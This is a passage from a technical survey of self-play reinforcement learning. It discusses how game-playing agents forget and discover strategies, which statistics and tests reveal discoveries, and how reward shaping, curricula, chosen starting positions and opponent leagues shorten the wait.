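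McDonald and colleagues suggest that incentives to keep the policy random may eliminate an attack that needs 15 precise steps. Opponents may also have learned to avoid or punish it. The researchers did not play the checkpoint that used the attack against later checkpoints, which would have helped show whether the policy had forgotten the attack or opponents had learned to counter it.

*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026) reports a different kind of decline. Tablut is a board game in which attackers and defenders have different pieces and goals. Up to the 75th training iteration, the agent won roughly 70–80% of its games against past checkpoints on either side. By the 100th, its win rate had fallen to 52% as defender and risen to 86% as attacker, while its overall rating had grown steadily. The defender may have forgotten something, but it also faced stronger attackers as newer checkpoints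 joined the pool. The paper suggests that the rules may favour the attackers or that defence may be harder to learn, but does not settle which.

### Current or past opponents

The obvious way to protect against forgetting is to keep playing old versions of the agent. If one in 20 opponents lights lamps, an agent that forgets how to stop this strategy loses 5% of its games as a result, so training keeps penalizing the forgetting. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) gives another reason to play past opponents, which is that a copy of the current policy is a moving target because it changes with every update.

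Many past versions of an agent are weak opponents, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that sampling evenly from all of them can waste a large number of games. Most systems therefore compromise. The drone-racing system in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing*, for example, saves about 55 checkpoints and favours recent ones. By its formula, the newest opponent appears in about 3.4% of the games against past selves and the oldest in about 0.09%.

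Experiments published in 2026 gave conflicting results on how much agents should train against older opponents. The clearest result in favour of a broad mix comes from *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026), which trained agents in a simulated badminton game. The agents played mostly recent checkpoints for three million steps, then continued either in the same way or with a wider range of past opponents. Agents that kept playing mostly recent opponents stopped improving at around three million steps, while those given the wider range improved until five or six million. The difference held on average over five runs, though individual runs varied.

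*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage when it used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other. A program evolved against one fixed opponent beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs on average. When each new program had to face all the earlier champions, later ones did better against the human-written programs. Because the human-written programs took no part in the evolution, this is stronger evidence than a win rate against the system's own past versions. However, the method differs considerably from training a neural network by self-play.

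In the card game Big 2, by contrast, agents did better when they trained only against their current selves than when they also played past checkpoints. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for 320,000 four-player games and found this in all six comparisons. Against three copies of a rule-based opponent, PPO agents won 43.5% of games after training only against their current selves, compared with 40.6% after also playing past checkpoints. With another learning method, the win rates were 32.5% and 28.8%.

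Patwa suggests that games against old checkpoints teach the agent to exploit mistakes it no longer makes, which is wasteful in a short run. A simpler possible explanation is that these games provided less training data. In current self-play, the agent learned from the moves of all four players. It did not learn from the moves of past checkpoints, so the same number of games could provide as little as a quarter of the data. Each result also comes from a single training run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that current opponents are better to train against, although it does show that using past ones can make training less efficient.

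In Gin Rummy, Kelidari and colleagues found that training against an unscheduled pool of past opponents broke down after about ten million steps. They avoided this by moving gradually from random opponents to past checkpoints, and then to a mix of past checkpoints and current self-play. Agents still tended to get worse after their peak. Over nine runs, the best checkpoint scored an average of 2.5 percentage points higher against the expert than the last one did, though picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the gap somewhat. Choosing past opponents that the agent often lost to worked about as well as the simple schedule.

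The same kind of prioritised choice did better in the fighting game, where its agents beat those from all the other methods. But when McDonald and colleagues trained new opponents to defeat each agent, the prioritised agents were not significantly harder to exploit than the ordinary PPO ones, so playing past versions had not clearly removed their weaknesses.

The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Playing against past opponents uses up games from the start, but it protects against forgetting only once the agent has learned something worth keeping. The game also matters, because a pool of past opponents is most useful where strategies beat each other in a cycle.

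These experiments provide little evidence about late discovery because they mostly compare overall strength, not how long the agent takes to find a particular strategy. The lamp game suggests that training against a pool could either help or hinder discovery. Against current copies, the ten-lamp plan stops being worthwhile once the agent blows out lamps in half its games. Against a pool, it remains worthwhile until half the opponents do so, which gives the agent longer to practise the plan but makes the defence less urgent. If no earlier version ever lit ten lamps, a pool of past versions is no better a source of the plan than the current agent.

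## How a new strategy shows in training statistics

An agent's win rate in self-play can't show whether it has discovered a new strategy. When two copies of an agent play a zero-sum game, their win rate averaged over both seats is always 50%, counting draws as half a win.

A model's win rate against a slightly older version of itself is a poor measure of improvement. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker) and a negotiation over resources. Against its own version from 16 training steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed Google model, its win rate rose from 12.5% before training to 67.4% at step 400. The Gemini figures are noisy. Many of the win rates for individual games are multiples of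 one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only 16 matches. Even so, the rise is far too large to be chance.

The steady 50–52% is equally consistent with Liu and colleagues' interpretation, that self-play kept providing a suitable challenge, and with a model that has stopped learning. The flat rewards in hide-and-seek are ambiguous in the same way.

Baker and colleagues pointed out that an agent's rating against a pool of old checkpoints can rise without any new plan. In the lamp game, an agent that takes coins on 99% of its turns beats one that takes them on 90% in about 79% of games. This lead of roughly 230 Elo points comes entirely from better execution of the old plan. Silver and colleagues' Elo curve for AlphaZero in chess passes the level of Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 300,000 training steps, but it also doesn't show what AlphaZero learned on the way.

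### More informative measures

Several other statistics can give a better indication, though each has a blind spot.

| Measure | Possible sign of a discovery | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Victory share | More wins come through one win condition | Plans without their own win condition; threats that opponents stop |
| Game length | Games end earlier, or last longer as players defend | Other causes of early endings; any change in a game of fixed length |
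| First-player win rate | The plan suits one seat better | Plans that help both seats equally |
| Frequency of key moves | The agent starts the plan more often | New combinations of moves that were already common |
| Policy entropy | Probability moves towards or away from the plan | Changes in a few positions; the direction is ambiguous |
| Value error | Results surprise the network where the plan leads | Rare positions, which hardly affect the average |
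| Results between checkpoints | The new version suddenly beats recent ones | The reason it wins |

Victory share is the most direct measure of a strategy that the rules define as a separate way to win, such as the scientific victories that ZeusAI's developers plotted. It doesn't help with a strategy like building a fort in hide-and-seek, so Baker and colleagues tracked boxes and ramps instead.

Game length and first-player win rate are easy to record but hard to interpret. In Liu and colleagues' training run, the average game grew from 1.69 moves at the start to 7.63 at step 128 and 9.55 at step 400. The shortest complete game of tic-tac-toe takes five moves, so many early games probably ended with an illegal or unreadable move. The first player had the first chance to make such a mistake, which would explain why it won only 42.7% of games at the start. By step 400 it won 62.4%. Much of the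 early change in both statistics probably came from learning to play legally. The averages also combine three different games, so they don't show which one changed.

The frequency of key moves is often the earliest sign of a new strategy, because an agent has to attempt a plan before it can complete it. In the lamp game, the average number of lamps lit per game can rise long before anyone lights ten. But a strategy may depend on the order of moves, which their frequency doesn't measure. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, a simulated humanoid boxer chooses from a handful of learned skills. Switching from one particular skill to another makes it lean back to avoid a punch, and switching in the opposite direction makes it throw a powerful punch. The boxer could discover that punch without using either skill more often.

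Value error is the average squared difference between the value estimate and the result, which AlphaZero also reduces in training. For the player with nine lamps and one turn left, the position is worth −0.8 if the agent takes coins 90% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.36. If the agent starts lighting the tenth lamp every time, the result is always +1, and the error jumps to 3.24 until the network learns the new value. If only one position in 1,000 is like this, the overall average rises by just 0.003. Researchers can see the jump only if they calculate the error separately for positions with many lamps.

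### When a good defence hides the strategy

A strategy's share of victories can fall without the strategy becoming less important. Suppose one player can either try for a special win or play for points, while the opponent can either guard against the special win or ignore it. The table gives the first player's chance of winning.

| | Opponent ignores the threat | Opponent guards |
|---|---|---|
| Player tries for the special win | 80% | 30% |
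| Player plays for points | 50% | 60% |

The drawback of guarding is that it helps a player who was going for points all along. Until the opponent learns to guard, the player should always try for the special win, which decides 80% of games during that period.

Once both sides play as well as possible, the opponent guards in half of the games and the player tries for the special win in one game out of six. Each of the player's two plans then wins 55% of the time, so the player can't gain by switching between them, and the opponent can't gain by guarding more or less often. If every win after an attempt is a special win, the share of games that end in a special win is now one-sixth of 55%, or about 9%.

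The share of special wins has dropped from 80% to 9%, but the opponent still gives something up in half of all games to prevent one. Counting attempts and defensive moves would show this. In 7 Wonders Duel, for example, one could count how often a player reaches four or five different scientific symbols and how often the opponent then discards a green card.

### Counting rare successes

Chance makes the first successes with a strategy hard to interpret. Suppose an agent plays in batches of 3,000 games, about the number ZeusAI played between rounds of retraining. If the games are independent, the number of successes per batch varies as follows.

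| True share | Average successes per batch | Chance of no success | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.02 points |
| 0.1% | 3 | 5% | 0.06 points |
| 1% | 30 | Almost zero | 0.18 points |
| 20% | 600 | Almost zero | 0.73 points |

At a share of 20%, the standard error is less than 4% of the share, so one batch gives a good estimate. At 0.1%, the standard error is 58% of the share, so a batch with one success and a batch with six could easily come from the same policy.

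A rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 1% is practically invisible on an ordinary axis from 0 to 100%, even though successes have become 100 times as common. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same height. In the take-off example with six choices, an ordinary plot would look flat for the first 98% of training, but on a logarithmic plot the curve would by then have risen almost a third of the way to 53%.

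Researchers need enough games to see such early progress. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a batch without a success has to be plotted as an upper limit instead of a point. If $n$ games contain no success, the true share of successful games is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or 0.1% for 3,000 games. Pooling batches gives better estimates. Around ten successes are enough for a standard error of about a third of the share, but if the share is one in 100,000, collecting ten takes a million games, more than twice as many as in ZeusAI's whole run.

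### Finding the point of change

A change-point test looks for the moment when a rate changed. One of the simplest is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which adds up small excesses that would prove little on their own. If $x_t$ is the number of successes in batch $t$, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)}.$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the average count before the change and $\lambda_1$ is the higher average the researcher wants to detect. The constant $k$ is the count that fits both averages equally well. Counts above $k$ raise the total and counts below $k$ lower it, but the total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out a later rise.

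For a change from three successes per batch to nine, $k$ is about 5.5. The researcher declares a change when the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 6.4, false alarms average at least 1,100 batches apart. Here is an invented series of eight batches.

| Batch | Successes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.0 |
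| 7 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The alarm comes at batch 8. Even the highest count, nine, would be weak evidence of a change by itself, because at the old rate there is about a 40% chance of seeing a count of nine or more somewhere in 140 batches. Four high counts in a row are much less likely. The total was last at zero after batch 4, so batch 5 is the best estimate of when the change began.

The test needs a sensible starting rate, which is hard to choose if the chance level drifts as the policy changes. It should also use newly generated games, because a long training window like ZeusAI's would blur the change. A researcher who runs the test on 20 statistics at once will get more false alarms and should raise the threshold. An alarm shows only that successes became more common. The agent may have learned the strategy, or its opponent may have become worse at stopping it.

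### AlphaZero's chess openings

Chess has no separate win condition for each opening, so researchers have tracked AlphaZero's openings by their moves. Silver and colleagues plotted the share of self-play games that used each of 12 human openings, all played more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all 12 without seeing human games and played each of them frequently during training. The plot cannot show openings that people rarely play, because the list comes from human games. An opening also depends on both players' moves, so its share may fall because either side has started choosing different moves.

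In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in training runs of one million steps. They then recorded the probability each checkpoint's policy gave to moves in selected positions. They did not use tree search, so the results show the network's initial preference, which is not necessarily the move AlphaZero would have played.

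White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them roughly equal probabilities. These hardly changed for about 25,000 steps. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network came to favor sensible openings. Moving the king's pawn two squares, the most popular first move in human chess, went from an ordinary option to an established one in about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Black's four standard pawn replies to it started with a combined probability of 20%, as expected for four of 20 equally likely moves, and reached 80% in the same period.

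The policy favoured some moves only briefly during training. In games where both sides had opened by advancing their king's pawns, it began to favour two second moves for White, one with the queen's pawn and one with a knight, but it dropped the pawn move almost as quickly as it had adopted it. Someone who checked only the start and end of training would have missed the pawn move's brief popularity.

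McGrath and colleagues suggest that the long flat period occurred because AlphaZero first had to learn what the pieces were worth, since a better opening brings little benefit to a player who then gives pieces away. Rare successes, which delay a ten-lamp win, are an unlikely cause because every game includes a first move and a result. To find out when AlphaZero learned the value of pieces, they fitted a simple formula that predicted the network's value estimates from features of the position, such as the difference in pieces. The value of pieces became important between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, just before the openings changed. King safety, threats and the mobility of pieces mattered from about 32,000 steps. This order fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that one kind of knowledge caused the other.

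McGrath and colleagues also considered whether the openings changed because AlphaZero had used up the random games that filled its training buffer at the start. At 4,096 positions per step, it would have gone through those games within 250 steps, far too early to explain the change. The timing still depends on the training settings, and they expect that it would shift if self-play received updated networks more or less often. If the program used each position only once and took no more than 30 positions per game on average, 25,000 steps would amount to at least 3.4 million games.

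Discovering a new strategy can raise or lower the entropy of first-move choices. During training, entropy fell from 4.32 bits, when all 20 first moves were equally likely, to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits after a million steps in three runs. These values correspond to about seven or eight equally likely moves. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century, because early players almost always moved the king's pawn and later ones found good alternatives.

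McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The runs varied more in the replies they played most often. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply with a knight move known as the Berlin defence or by moving a pawn one square.

| Reply to the Ruy Lopez | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
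| Berlin defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn move | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Chess theory rates the two replies about equally, so neither pair of runs had missed anything important. But a researcher who saw only the first run might have concluded that AlphaZero does not discover the Berlin defence. Broader chess knowledge was more consistent across runs. When McGrath and colleagues tested a second run for a wide range of human chess concepts, the concepts became detectable inside the network at very similar times as in the first.

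Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, also studied games between checkpoints. He received 100 random games from each of three pairings and gave his opinion before seeing the other results. In his view, the network at 16,000 steps often misjudged the value of pieces, while the one at 32,000 valued them well but underestimated attacks on its king. He thought the 128,000-step version judged which attacks would work much better than the 64,000-step version did. An expert can notice changes that nobody thought to count, but this is one person's judgement and gives no error rate.

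Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned short-term tactics before long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this by playing pairs of checkpoints against each other, with 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones for each pair. From 32,000 to 64,000 steps, the newer version's advantage was 365 Elo points in tactical openings and 343 in positional ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, it was 152 and 123. The 22-point difference in the first comparison is small enough to be chance. The 29-point difference in the second is clearer, but each set contained only ten openings, and McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial. Still, rating each type of position separately can give some indication of what improved, which the overall rating cannot.

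### Reasoning patterns in SPIRAL

Language models provide another kind of record because they write out their reasoning before they move. Liu and colleagues collected 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to maths problems from training steps 0, 128 and 400. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to find and count recurring patterns of reasoning. The three main patterns were going through cases one by one, calculating expected values, and recognising regularities.

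All three became more common in the games. The late-training figures were as follows.

| Pattern | Share in poker games | Share in maths solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Going through cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising regularities | 35% | 45% |

Average scores on maths tests also rose, from 31.2 to 39.6, although the model had trained only on games. Liu and colleagues conclude that the patterns carried over from the games to maths. The counts are suggestive, but they don't show that the patterns caused the better scores, because a model can write about expected values without basing its answer on them.

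The method has other weak points. The poker sample focused on games that the model won, so the figures may not represent its play as a whole. Liu and colleagues spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels by hand but give no error rate. If the 290 games were spread evenly over the three checkpoints, the 78% figure would have a standard error of about four points. The data include nothing between steps 128 and 400, so they can't show whether a pattern appeared suddenly or grew steadily.

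Written reasoning can also show a failure that self-play results don't. In a version without separate reward baselines for the two players, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and its maths accuracy fell from 35% to 12%, even though its average win rate against itself would have stayed at 50%.

### Comparing a final policy with its past

A common check is to play the final policy against its earlier checkpoints. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery*, published in 2026, did this for four games between simulated robots: sumo, fencing, air hockey and boxing. The final policy, trained for 70,000 updates, played checkpoints from 2,000 updates onward. Each pairing played 1,000 games in each of three training runs.

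The final policy won most of its games against early versions, but won less often and drew more against later ones. In boxing, it won more than 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint, so it was probably still improving when training stopped.

In all four games, the final policy's wins and draws together exceeded 50% against every checkpoint. This standard is lenient, since a policy with 30% wins, 30% draws and 40% losses would meet it while losing more often than it won. The results are also averages over three runs, which could hide a run in which the policy had forgotten how to beat an old opponent. The test can't reveal cycles among earlier checkpoints, as a full win-rate matrix can, because only the final policy played the others.

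The robots also continued to use several of their skills during games. This is weaker evidence that each skill was useful, because training directly rewarded the policy for varying its choices. The robots did not learn identical sets of skills in the three runs, but in every run they learned ways to move around and strike.

### Confirming a discovery

A sudden rise in a victory share is a good reason to suspect a discovery. Three further tests can make the case much stronger.

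A new strategy can be tested by playing the new checkpoint against the old one. It is best to use the last checkpoint before the change and the first one after it, because a wider gap leaves more time for unrelated improvements. If the new version's true win rate is 55%, about 800 games give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It also helps to count how many of the wins came through the new strategy. The old version has probably not learned to defend against it, so the result may exaggerate how well the strategy works against a prepared opponent.

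One test is to **forbid the strategy** and measure how much performance drops. The ban can block a key move or change the rules, for example so that six scientific symbols no longer win the game. If the strategy matters, the new checkpoint should do worse under the ban, while the old one should do about as well as before.

The size of the loss can overstate or understate the strategy's value. In the original lamp game, an agent that lights a lamp every turn always beats a coin-taker. If a ban stops it from lighting the tenth lamp, it loses every game, so its win rate drops by 100 percentage points. But with time to adapt, the agent would take coins and win half its games, so the strategy is worth only 50 points.

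The example with the guarding opponent has the reverse problem. The player wins 55% of games with either plan, so banning the special win doesn't change its win rate at first. Once the opponent learns to stop guarding, the player's win rate falls to 50%. A reliable measurement therefore requires training both sides further under the ban.

A single run, such as the one behind ZeusAI's late discovery, can't show how often or how soon a training method finds a strategy, so researchers should repeat the run with other seeds. Even if three out of three runs find the strategy, the 95% interval for the chance of success in another run extends down to 29%. Researchers should also use the same definition of discovery in every run and include the runs that never meet it. If a run ends after 400,000 games without a discovery, its waiting time is more than 400,000 games, and leaving it out would make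 the average wait look too short.

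## What shortens the wait

A strategy takes a long time to discover when an agent rarely completes it by chance, or when failed attempts reduce its reward so much that it stops trying. Researchers can ease either problem by changing the rewards, the game, the starting positions or the opponents, or by letting the agent play many more games. Every remedy except extra games changes what the agent practises, so it can also bias what the agent learns.

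### Rewarding progress towards a win

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps that people expect to lead to a win. In the lamp game, the obvious choice is a bonus for each lamp. An untrained agent's average result is about 0.35 higher if it opens with a coin than if it opens with a lamp, so a bonus of 0.4 per lamp would make the lamp the more rewarding opening. The agent would then light more lamps and eventually start to complete sets of ten.

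The same bonus does harm if lamps are a poor plan. If the opponent can blow out a lamp, for example, an agent could light one on all ten turns and still lose. It would collect 4.0 in bonuses, for a total of 3.0 after the loss, whereas winning with coins earns only 1.0, so the agent would go on lighting lamps and losing.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. A person writes a function $\phi(s)$, the potential, which gives each position a score for how promising it looks. When a move takes the agent from position $s$ to position $s'$, its reward becomes

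$$r' = r + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

The agent gains reward by moving to a more promising position and loses it by moving to a less promising one. If there is no discounting and the potential $\phi$ is zero once the game ends, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total reward from position $s$ onwards is the result of the game minus $\phi(s)$. Subtracting the same $\phi(s)$ from the value of every available move doesn't change which move is best. This guarantee goes back to work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999.

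The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. With a potential of 0.1 per lamp, an agent that opens with a lamp gains 0.1 immediately but loses it again by the end of the game. Its average total remains −0.17, so the average update still favours coins.

The potential can help while the value estimate is poor. PPO usually gives more weight to changes in the predicted result that come soon after a move, and the potential supplies such changes before the network has learned to predict them. Once the network predicts the shaped rewards accurately, its estimate is what it would be without shaping, minus the potential. That difference cancels the shaping reward in every $\delta_t$, so shaping no longer changes the advantages.

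The hint can still affect which strategy an agent learns in a limited training run. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes agents for an online strategy game, where the hint was a potential that combined land, army and castles. With different weights on the three, one agent expanded more aggressively, another hoarded its army and a third prioritized castles.

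### Shaped rewards in Dota 2 and Generals.io

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, relied on shaped rewards. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base, and a game lasts about 20,000 time steps. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added reward signals for events such as collecting resources and heroes dying. They chose these signals at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game. They also subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, which kept the game zero-sum.

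Berner and colleagues call the extra signals important for successful training, but the agent could learn something without them. A small run rewarded only for winning reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, though it was far less sample-efficient. In their ratings, a random agent scores 0, a scripted agent about 100 and the final OpenAI Five above 250. An agent rated 8.3 points above another wins about 80% of their games, so the agent rewarded only for winning was far stronger than the scripted agent but far weaker than OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five also trained on a much larger scale, so the difference in reward does not explain all of its lead.

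Reward shaping probably influenced how OpenAI Five played. Berner and colleagues think it did, although they did not isolate the effect. Early in training, the system preferred large group fights to building up resources. It won quickly if a fight went well but had no way to recover if it fell behind.

They also varied how heavily each hero's own rewards were weighted against the team's. Purely individual rewards worked best at the very start, and an even mix worked best somewhat later. A hero's own rewards are easier to connect to its moves, but the team's reward is closer to what wins the game.

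Seven years later, in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to a superhuman level without shaped rewards. In Generals.io, two players spread their armies across a mostly hidden grid, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. The agent received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, although its self-play games averaged about 730 turns. During two months on the public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

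Straka and colleagues tested shaping separately, in four pairs of smaller runs. Their potential rewarded a lead in army size and in territory.

| Training time | Average lead of the shaped runs | Games won by the shaped runs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 150 Elo points | 75% |
| 48 hours | 90 Elo points | 65% |

The shrinking lead fits the view that a potential helps most while the value estimate is poor. But that lead is an average, and the pairs varied widely. After 48 hours, two pairs were level, while in the other two the shaped run still led by 152 and 219 points. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage to narrow further at the scale of the final agent, which trained on roughly ten times as much play as these runs, but they did not test this. In a web account, Straka instead describes shaped runs as learning more slowly early on and later becoming unstable. The paper deserves more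 weight because it documents its comparison much more fully.

An earlier Generals.io agent is more direct evidence of a missing strategy. It learned to imitate human games, then trained by self-play on the win/loss reward. According to Straka, it always became extremely aggressive, mostly gathering its army and attacking. This was enough to reach the top 100 on the ladder, but players who could defend and build a lasting advantage beat it.

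With shaping, the agent expanded much more effectively and won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped version. It also sometimes captured a castle, which the unshaped version never did. Capturing a castle takes 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every two turns, so the agent needs 80 to 100 turns to recover the units it spent. However, the developers counted castles directly in the shaping potential, so the agent did not have to discover on its own that castles were valuable.

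The 2026 agent managed without this hint, probably because it had far more practice. Its settings imply about 40 billion turns of self-play, compared with about 143 million samples for the earlier agent. The newer agent also had a different network and did not start from human games, so practice may not be the whole explanation.

### Making the game easier at first

Even with that much practice, training on the win/loss reward alone was ineffective on the full-size map, because the generals start at least 17 steps apart and a random policy very rarely captures the enemy general. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals two to six steps apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 games against a random player, they widened the range, until it reached 17 to 28 steps.

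A curriculum like this would work in the lamp game too. If six lamps were enough to win, an untrained player would light at least six in about 38% of its games. The requirement could then rise to ten as the agent improved. The final stage is the real game, so the agent has a chance to unlearn habits that suit only the easier versions. But someone has to decide that lamps are the part of the game to make easier.

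OpenAI Five's training games varied at random instead of becoming steadily harder. Berner and colleagues were concerned about rewards that require a long and very specific series of actions. If any deviation leaves the agent worse off, a longer series makes it less likely to explore the skill thoroughly. They also wanted to keep the agent from settling into a narrow way of playing in a repetitive environment, and to prepare it for the variety of human strategies.

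Among other things, they varied the health of Roshan, a strong neutral monster that drops valuable items when it dies. A weak team that attacks Roshan at full strength risks losing its heroes without gaining anything, so training makes the attack less likely. When Roshan has little health, even a clumsy attack can succeed. In terms of the earlier model, the easier games raise the chance of completing the plan above the level at which starting it is worthwhile. The network also received information about Roshan's health setting, so in principle it could learn to attack only when the fight looked winnable.

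Berner and colleagues also varied which area of the map each hero was assigned to, but a comparison with and without this change showed little benefit.

A similar problem arises when developers add an action partway through training, as OpenAI did with "buyback", which lets a dead hero pay to return to the game. The agent is likely to time its first attempts badly and may quickly learn never to use the action. A skilled agent can be especially vulnerable to this, because it already has good alternatives and loses more by experimenting.

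### Starting games partway through a plan

Starting some games in the middle of a plan also makes success more likely. An agent that takes coins 90% of the time lights all ten lamps in one game out of ten billion. If it starts with six lamps lit and four turns left, it lights all ten in one game out of 10,000. The rules and rewards stay the same, and the value estimate for six lamps can begin to improve before the agent reaches that position on its own.

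KataGo's developers used chosen starting positions to teach it problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed, and some early choices still matter up to 100 moves later. According to the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that ran the KataGo project, earlier Go programs missed many of the key moves. KataGo did too, even after ordinary training had made it one of the strongest programs available. The problem's shapes are very unusual, and the approximate judgements that work well in ordinary games are not precise enough for its fights.

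The team trained KataGo on the problem for another week, using 28 graphics processors. The training games started from the following positions.

| Starting position | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games | About 30% |
| The problem's initial position | About 12% |
| Positions from human solutions and KataGo's own preferred lines | About 58% |

The ordinary games kept KataGo from losing its general skill. In the other games, nobody told it which move people thought best or who was ahead.

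During the week, KataGo kept rediscovering known human variations and switching between them. It did not find the "guzumi", a very strange move that people believe belongs to the main line, until the last few days. It also suggested three new moves. The best line people had found ended in a three-point win for Black, but KataGo predicted that White would win by one or two points with the new moves. Early human analysis supported the new moves but did not settle whether they were correct.

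This is good evidence that self-play can learn a strategy it had previously missed if its games visit the right positions, but weaker evidence that KataGo would have found the guzumi unaided, because many games started from lines that people had already worked out. The three new moves are better evidence of unaided discovery, although they too were close to human analysis. Jane Street describes the run as informal and leaves open whether starting only from the initial position would have worked. Even after training, KataGo needed tens of thousands of simulations in some lines before it settled on what seemed to be the right move.

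More recent methods choose starting positions automatically. Go-Exploit, a variant of AlphaZero, saves positions from past games or from the search tree and starts new games from randomly chosen ones. If the search reaches a position with six lamps, a later game can start there even if the agent would never get there in play.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, favour positions that the program misjudged. They define the regret of position $s_t$ as

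$$\mathcal{R}(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i)-z\bigr)^2,$$

where $V(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it chose in position $s_i$, $z$ is the result and $T$ marks the end of the game. Regret is therefore roughly the average squared error of the program's predictions from that position onwards. For positions that the search examined but never played, a network estimates the regret. In their main experiments, half of the games start from a buffer of 100 high-regret positions.

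Tsai and colleagues first tried the idea on a small decision tree in which only one path always leads to a reward. An agent that started from high-regret positions earned more than one that always started at the root or one that restarted at random. In Othello, Hex and Go on a small board, their program finished on average 77 Elo points ahead of AlphaZero and 89 ahead of Go-Exploit. A 77-point lead corresponds to a score of about 61%.

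Tsai and colleagues then continued training a strong Go program that already won 69.3% of its games against a version of KataGo. Its win rate rose to 78.2% with regret-guided starts, compared with 70.2% with ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2% with Go-Exploit. This suggests that a program can have correctable weaknesses that further ordinary self-play does little to fix. In the board games, however, they measured playing strength, not how long the program took to find a particular strategy.

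Regret can fail to identify positions where a long plan would win. Suppose an agent that mostly takes coins has five lamps, no coins and five turns left. It correctly predicts that it will lose, so the regret is close to zero, even though five more lamps would have won.

If the agent happens to light all ten lamps, however, a predicted loss becomes a win and the error is 4, the largest possible. Suppose the average error over the rest of the game is 2 and the other 99 positions in the buffer have a regret of 1. With Tsai and colleagues' settings, the program would pick the new position for about 91% of its restarts from the buffer. But if the next game from there ends in the predicted loss, the stored regret falls by half. The method therefore gives the agent some extra practice from a position that led to a lucky win, which helps most if the agent can soon win from there again.

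### Using different opponents and goals

Opponents can also bring a neglected strategy into the training games. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against past versions of itself, and met those versions less often once it could beat them. But past versions can bring back only strategies that the agent has already played.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more varied pool called a league. It contained main agents and two kinds of exploiter. Main exploiters trained to beat the main agents, while league exploiters trained to find weaknesses across the whole league. An exploiter can specialise in an odd strategy that would fail against most opponents, as long as it beats its target. The main agents then have to learn to counter that strategy.

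An exploiter still has to find the strategy first. In the lamp game, an exploiter that trains from scratch against a coin-taker faces much the same wait as any other agent, because its early, incomplete attempts lose. It would do better if it had learned from human games in which people sometimes light all ten lamps. According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaStar's training used statistics from human games in this way, for decisions such as build order. Human games make known strategies much easier to reach, but they can keep an agent close to human habits.

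Reward randomisation, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes the agent's goals instead. They train agents in versions of a game with randomly altered rewards, then test the resulting policies in the original game and train the best ones further. In the lamp game, one could draw a bonus for each coin and a bonus for each lamp at random between 0 and 1. In about one in five of these altered games, the lamp bonus would exceed the coin bonus by enough to make an untrained agent favour opening with a lamp. If training in one of these games produced an agent that always lights lamps, a test under the original rewards would show that it beats every coin-taker.

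The designer has to include lamps among the events that can earn a reward, but doesn't need to know that ten lamps win. A longer list covers more strategies but also produces more altered games in which agents learn nothing useful.

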